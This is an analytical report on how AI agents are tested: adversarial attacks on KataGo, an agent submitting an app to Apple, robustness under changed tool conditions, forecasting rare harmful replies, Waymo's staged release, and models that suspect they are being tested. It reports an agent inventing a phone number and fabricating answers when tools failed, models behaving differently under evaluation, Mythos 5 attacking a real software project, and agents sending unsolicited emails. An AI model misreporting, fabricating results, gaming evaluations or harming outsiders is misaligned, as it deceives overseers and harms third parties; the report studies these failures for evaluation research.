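In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game match against KataGo with a two-stone head start. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the head start at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game plus 30-second overtime periods, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game heavily, then won the second by 4.5 points with an opening that left KataGo less room to catch up. 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026) reports that Shin won the third by 11.5 points.

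Shin, the best player in the world, beat KataGo after receiving two stones, seemingly by playing Go very well and protecting his early lead. Pelrine, a much weaker player who knew the trap, beat an older KataGo bot after giving it nine stones. The versions and conditions differed, but the difference in handicap is still striking.

### How far the result applies

A high win rate against ordinary opponents, even the best ones, therefore puts no limit on how often an agent will lose to an opponent chosen to beat it. One counterexample is enough to show this, and the evidence for this one is unusually good. The code and game records are public, KataGo's developer confirmed both attacks, and many players have reproduced the ring attack.

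The result does not show that such opponents are common. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either weakness before they did. Simple tricks, such as playing at random or copying KataGo's moves in mirror image, rarely worked when it had four or more visits. Someone choosing an analysis program in 2021 could reasonably have relied on KataGo's record. The risk was higher after publication, because a person could learn the trap by studying a few games.

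Finding the trap also took far more access than an ordinary opponent has. The adversary trained on about a million games. If it made 150 moves per game, and half of its 600 visits per move used the victim's network, it queried that network about 45 billion times, not counting the victim's own search. The victim never changed during a game or learned from its losses. On a public server, the adversary played about 2,300 games in a month. At that rate, an attacker would need about 36 years to play a million games there, and the operator would probably notice the attack.

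Publishing a network removes much of this obstacle. Anyone who downloads KataGo can play against a fixed copy in private and keep only the tactics that work. These tactics help against a live opponent that runs the same network or a similar one, if its owner doesn't replace the network before the attack is ready. The attacker also needs enough computing power and a reliable way to tell success from failure, which Go's score provides. With an agent built on an open language model, the attacker may have the model but not the owner's instructions, tools and safeguards, so a method that works on the copy could fail on the real agent.

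Keeping a network private makes its weaknesses harder to find, but an attack developed against a similar system can still work, as FineArt's losses show. Some weaknesses also take far less effort to find than playing a million games. Customers needed only a few chat messages to talk Anthropic's shop agent into discounts.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust agent, because the rules allow few kinds of move, the program is vastly better than people, and its training consists entirely of contests. This is a good argument, but someone would still have to attack a trading program or a hacking agent to find out how exploitable it is.

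A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. The original adversary made little progress against KataGo with search for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked. If the researchers had stopped earlier, they might have concluded that a superhuman KataGo was safe from this kind of attack.

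## Ways to test agents outside a closed arena

The attacks on KataGo exposed weaknesses in how an agent plays under fixed rules. An agent that works with live websites, customers or traffic also meets conditions that no one set in advance. To test how it handles them, researchers can give it a real task, deliberately change its conditions, extrapolate from its worst results, or release it gradually and count the outcomes.

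### Real tasks in real settings

Kapoor and colleagues use five dimensions to decide whether an evaluation is open-world:

- **Openness:** whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms.
- **Complexity and duration:** whether the task would take a person days or weeks.
- **Number of tasks:** whether there are few enough to study each one closely.
- **Human intervention:** whether people may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability under test.
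- **Method of evaluation:** whether researchers mainly read the agent's logs or just compute a score.

No single dimension determines whether a test counts as open-world. Claude's playing of a Pokémon game counts even though the game ran in a sandbox, because it was one very long task that people judged by how Claude played. Anthropic's search for flaws in Firefox took place in a real setting, but its main purpose was to fix the browser, so it counts only to the extent that someone systematically documents what the agent did.

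For their app-store experiment, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. They asked for a simple app because they wanted to test the agent on the paperwork more than the programming. In about 45 minutes the agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it for review, and Apple approved it ten days later.

Building and submitting the app cost $25. The agent spent nearly all the rest of the $1,000 checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, it handed these checks to helper agents and shortened its notes, unprompted, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

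People intervened five times, but four of those had nothing to do with the agent's ability. For example, Apple's rules require a person for some steps, and the software running the agent crashed once. Only the fifth, over the lost login details, was avoidable. The agent asked for help with those, but it invented a phone number instead of asking for one. The researchers had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this encouraged it to make up the number.

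Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and its screenshots had visible formatting errors. The researchers discovered the invented number only when they read the logs afterward. If they had recorded only whether Apple published the app, they would have missed these problems.

One success in one attempt shows that the task is possible, but the true success rate could be as low as 5%, by the reasoning used earlier for clean records. The agent may also have had an easy run. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the experiment could not show how the agent would handle a rejection. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers also report success rates over many attempts, or per dollar spent, where they can afford to.

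One success is enough evidence for some decisions but not others. The researchers wanted to warn app stores that agents might soon flood them with submissions, and for that they only needed to show that an agent can submit an app. They told Apple four weeks before publishing the result. Setup took about eight hours of work and $50, which a spammer could spread over thousands of apps. But a company that wants an agent to submit its apps every week needs to know the success rate, which this experiment can't provide.

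Observers can also disagree about what a success means. Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. It passed 99% of a standard set of tests and could compile the Linux operating system, but once it reached about 100,000 lines of code, fixing one fault tended to break something else. Enthusiasts compared the compiler with what agents could do before, while critics compared it with a professional product. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state what ability they are measuring and what a successful run would show.

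### Changing the conditions on purpose

In controlled variation, researchers train or choose an agent, measure it under ordinary conditions, and then change one condition at a time. In an open-world evaluation, by contrast, many things vary at once and the researcher controls few of them.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 12 simulated tools for looking up places in Beijing, distances and ticket prices. In a typical task, the agent was given a phone number and had to find where the place was. No single tool could do this, so the agent had to look up the place's name with one tool and its coordinates with another. The researchers trained one version of the model to imitate worked examples, and another by trial and error, with rewards mainly for correct answers. The table shows how many of 880 test tasks each version answered correctly at the end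 of training.

| Condition | Trained on examples | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 82% | 91% |
| Request padded with irrelevant text | 75% | 61% |
| Different discount on adult tickets | 69% | 92% |
| Ticket-price tool fails but names a replacement | 49% | 89% |
| Ticket-price tool returns nothing | 46% | 50% |
| Tools must run in the opposite order | 40% | 44% |
| Medical registration instead of places | 59% | 88% |

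The version trained by reward did much better when a tool named its replacement but worse when the request contained irrelevant text, so neither version was more robust in general. Both lost about half their accuracy when the tools had to run in the opposite order. The tools' descriptions gave the new order, but both versions often acted as though the old one still applied.

Training could improve an agent under ordinary conditions while making it worse under changed ones. Before training, the model correctly answered 29% of the ordinary tasks and 20% of the reversed-order tasks. Halfway through training on examples, it correctly answered 81% of the ordinary tasks but only 13% of the reversed ones. Its accuracy on the reversed tasks rose to 40% by the end, but a contest held at the halfway point with only ordinary tasks would have missed the decline.

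Lv and colleagues also set tasks that no agent could complete, because a necessary tool had failed and had no substitute. The untrained model correctly declined 12% of these tasks, while the versions saved during training on examples declined at most 0.3%. The version trained by reward often noted that the tool was broken and then made up an answer, in one case assuming a distance of 10,000 meters. The researchers suggest that training on tasks that always had an answer taught the agents to produce one. The hacking agents that faced impossible exercises had a similar problem, since they too earned nothing by stopping.

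In the study, the researchers easily reduced this fault by replacing 30% of the worked examples with altered ones, including some in which the right response was to stop. The fully trained model then declined 99.6% of the impossible tasks. It had not learned to refuse everything, because its accuracy in three of the most difficult changed conditions came within 10% of its ordinary level. But the altered examples included the same broad kinds of change as the test, such as failed tools that named a replacement, so the improvement doesn't show how the agent would handle a kind of change that nobody had thought of.

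The percentages probably don't apply to the much stronger models of late 2026. The general pattern is more credible, because Lv and colleagues found it again when they replaced one simulated tool with a live driving-distance service and retrained the model.

Zhu and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness covers only the conditions that the testers declared and tried. Someone testing a research agent could run it on the live web, on a fixed collection of pages, and on copies of the web from several dates. Similar results in all three would support a claim about those three conditions. Varying conditions in this controlled way can show which changes harm an agent and by how much, but only for changes the researcher thought to include.

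### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Some failures are so rare that no affordable test is likely to produce one. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast them from the queries that come closest to causing a failure. Even if a model gives an acceptable reply to a query, it may have a small chance of giving a harmful one. The researchers estimate this probability, p, for each query in the test, either by sampling many replies or by reading it from the model's own output probabilities. They then convert it into a score:

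ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises as p rises. The researchers take the ten highest scores and find the share of test queries that score at least as high as each. Statistical theory suggests that, for many kinds of data, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line at the extreme end:

ln(share of queries that score at least ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten points. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, then convert the score back into a probability:

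ψₙ = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

pₙ = e^(−e^(−ψₙ))

Suppose a test has 1,000 queries. On the fitted line, the worst query in 100 has a 10⁻⁵ probability of causing a failure, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻³ probability. Increasing the number of queries tenfold therefore multiplies the exponent by 0.6, from −5 to −3, and the formula implies that each further tenfold increase does the same. The exponent is −1.8 for the worst query in 10,000, which gives a probability of 1.6%, and −1.08 for the worst in 100,000, which gives about 8%. A test that took one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no failure, but after release someone might send a query that causes a failure about one time in twelve.

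Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% over a wider range of test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they overestimated the risk more often than they underestimated it. This is accurate enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but not a 1% risk from a 3% risk.

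The forecast assumes that the queries after release come from the same population as those in the test. It also assumes that the test was large enough to reach the part of the curve where the straight line holds. Because the fit relies on only ten queries, an unusual test set can make the forecast inaccurate. The first assumption is the weaker one because, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, attackers adapt their queries to the model and customers find new uses for it. The method is better suited to forecasting accidents than attacks, since an attacker who searches for a weakness, as the researchers did with KataGo, isn't drawing queries at random from any population.

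Even for a single query, the probability of a harmful reply can be hard to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some queries produced a harmful reply only after 10,000 or more samples. It estimates the probability with less computation by combining standard statistics for rare events with *steering*, which pushes a model toward a certain kind of output. Searching directly for a failure doesn't solve the problem, because finding one does not reveal how probable it is, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out.

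Simulating deployment, as Williams and colleagues did, gives realistic rates for common behaviors but not for very rare ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tries to measure rare behavior by provoking extreme resource use in 12 models and then estimating how often a reference set of prompts would cause it.

These methods suit chat models better than agents, because a chat reply costs a fraction of a cent and an agent's run may take hours. Even at $1 a run, trying 1,000 tasks 100 times each would cost $100,000. Forecasting single decisions with the kind of resampling that Anthropic applied to its incidents would be cheaper, but it would miss failures that build up over many steps.

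### Staged release and driverless cars

Releasing an agent into the open world gives the most direct evidence of how it behaves there. In a staged release, the developer starts with limited exposure, records the amount of exposure and what went wrong, and expands only if the results are good enough. Driverless cars have the longest record of staged release.

Driverless cars also began in a closed competition. In November 2007, DARPA held its Urban Challenge on a disused air base in California. Eleven cars had to follow a course of about 60 miles, obey traffic rules, and deal with each other and with cars driven by professionals. Six finished. The course had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and everyone driving on it had agreed to take part. The result showed that a car could handle simple traffic by itself, but it couldn't show how often such a car would injure someone in a city.

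Google hired people from the leading teams and in 2009 began a self-driving car project that later became Waymo. For years its cars drove on public roads with a person ready to take over. Waymo then removed the person in one area near Phoenix and opened the driverless service to the public there in 2020. It later added other cities and eventually freeways.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports Waymo's finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over that distance. This is the company's own analysis, and it depends on choosing a fair group of human drivers. But it is much stronger evidence than any contest result, because it counts real injuries over a known number of miles.

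Even this record is too short to show much about deaths. Human drivers in the United States are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so we would expect about three over 270 million miles. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as that average, they would have about a 4% chance of causing none. The rate on city streets differs from the national average, but the record would still be too short.

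The overall rate also doesn't show how the cars do in particular situations. In November 2026 several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, Fortune reports, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Waymo says nobody crashed or was hurt. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) reports that one of the two recalls did not yet have a fix.

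The good average is compatible with the freeway failures because construction closures make up a tiny share of all miles, just as OpenAI Five's ten straight losses were a tiny share of its games. The failures are also unlikely to be independent. Human drivers would each judge a closure separately, but a fleet runs the same software, so if one car misreads a closure, the next car probably will too.

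Releasing its cars in stages did help Waymo. It could withdraw from freeways and keep running on city streets, where it was giving more than half a million rides a week. If it had released its cars everywhere at once, it would have had no smaller service to fall back on.

A developer of language-model agents could copy much of this procedure by starting with few customers and narrow permissions, counting tasks as well as incidents, and deciding in advance which results would lead it to expand or scale back. Published tallies of agent incidents rarely give a rate today because the number of tasks is often missing.

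This would be harder than with cars because police, insurers and hospitals notice car crashes, but the owner of a computer system may never notice an intrusion. Developers also replace their models every few months, and one model's record is only weak evidence about the next.

### Agents that suspect a test

Test awareness limits what any staged test can show, however realistic the task. If an agent behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, its test results can be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. The problem is smaller in ordinary use, though an agent can also mistake real use for a test.

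The newest Claude models show high rates of test awareness. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines figures from the safety report that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated behavior tests, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

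A different measurement produced a much higher figure. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The two rates are compatible because a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behavior, which would count toward a figure like AISI's but not toward Anthropic's.

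Suppose a model passes 100 independent tests without misbehaving, and a skeptic excludes every test in which the model's suspicion might have improved its behavior. If that excludes 43% of the tests, 57 remain, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3% to about 5%. If it excludes 96%, only four remain, and the bound is 53%. The clean record is therefore still useful if Anthropic's figure captures all the suspicion that affects behavior, but almost useless if every suspicion affects it.

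A high rate shows that Mythos 5.2 often notices signs of a test, but neither rate shows that it behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether noticing makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a fair criticism, because the size of the effect determines how informative the tests are. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic says that Claude may point out a suspected test but should act as though the consequences may be real. A model that always acted this way could be aware of every test without making any of them less informative.

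Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated in simulation the AISI exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar behavior in models from other companies.

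They therefore recommend counting bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says nothing is real. This seems right when the model's reasons are poor, because it could give the same poor reasons outside the test. Good behavior in a suspected test deserves less weight, since a model trying to pass would behave well there however it behaved elsewhere. Comparing test scores alone therefore can't settle the disagreement that XenoSpectrum reported between Anthropic and AISI over the newer Claude models.

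Test awareness matters less when the question is what an agent can do. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it, since they thought a capable model would probably work this out anyway. An agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whether or not it believes it is being tested. The invented phone number is harder to interpret, because it concerned the agent's conduct rather than its ability, and the instructions may have encouraged it.

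### Realism and harm to outsiders

Connecting a test to real services and real people makes it more informative and harder for the agent to recognize as a test, but it also lets the agent harm those services and people. AISI gave its agents internet access for realism, and Mythos 5 used it to act against outsiders. Anthropic notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time but no longer is.

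AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This is a sensible rule for hacking tests, in which the model often runs without its usual safeguards and is told to attack. It also limits what researchers can learn. AISI's later simulations safely reproduced the model's reasoning, but the researchers knew what to recreate only because of what had happened in the open test.

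Milder experiments burden outsiders too. Kapoor and colleagues stopped their two rehearsals before submission to avoid making extra work for Apple's reviewers. They checked the agent daily, and a person had to approve the app's release, but nobody noticed the false phone number at the time. In AI Village, a long-running project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend that a second agent monitor the first in real time.

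Testers can also make only part of the environment real. Singh and colleagues describe a warehouse robot whose actual control software operates a real gripper inside a guarded cell, while the rest of the warehouse is simulated. A safety relay stops the robot if it presses too hard. The testers record what the test leaves out, such as contact with people, so that nobody later treats the result as evidence about those conditions.

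A comparable test for a software agent could use real tools and real web pages but hold every outgoing message, purchase or upload until a person approves it. Testers can block a harmful action and still count the attempt, since judging the agent's conduct mostly requires seeing what it tried to do. However, an agent whose messages never get a reply may begin to suspect a test, and the testers don't learn how the recipients would have responded. If AISI had held back Mythos 5's messages, nobody would have learned that the maintainer would refuse to approve its code.
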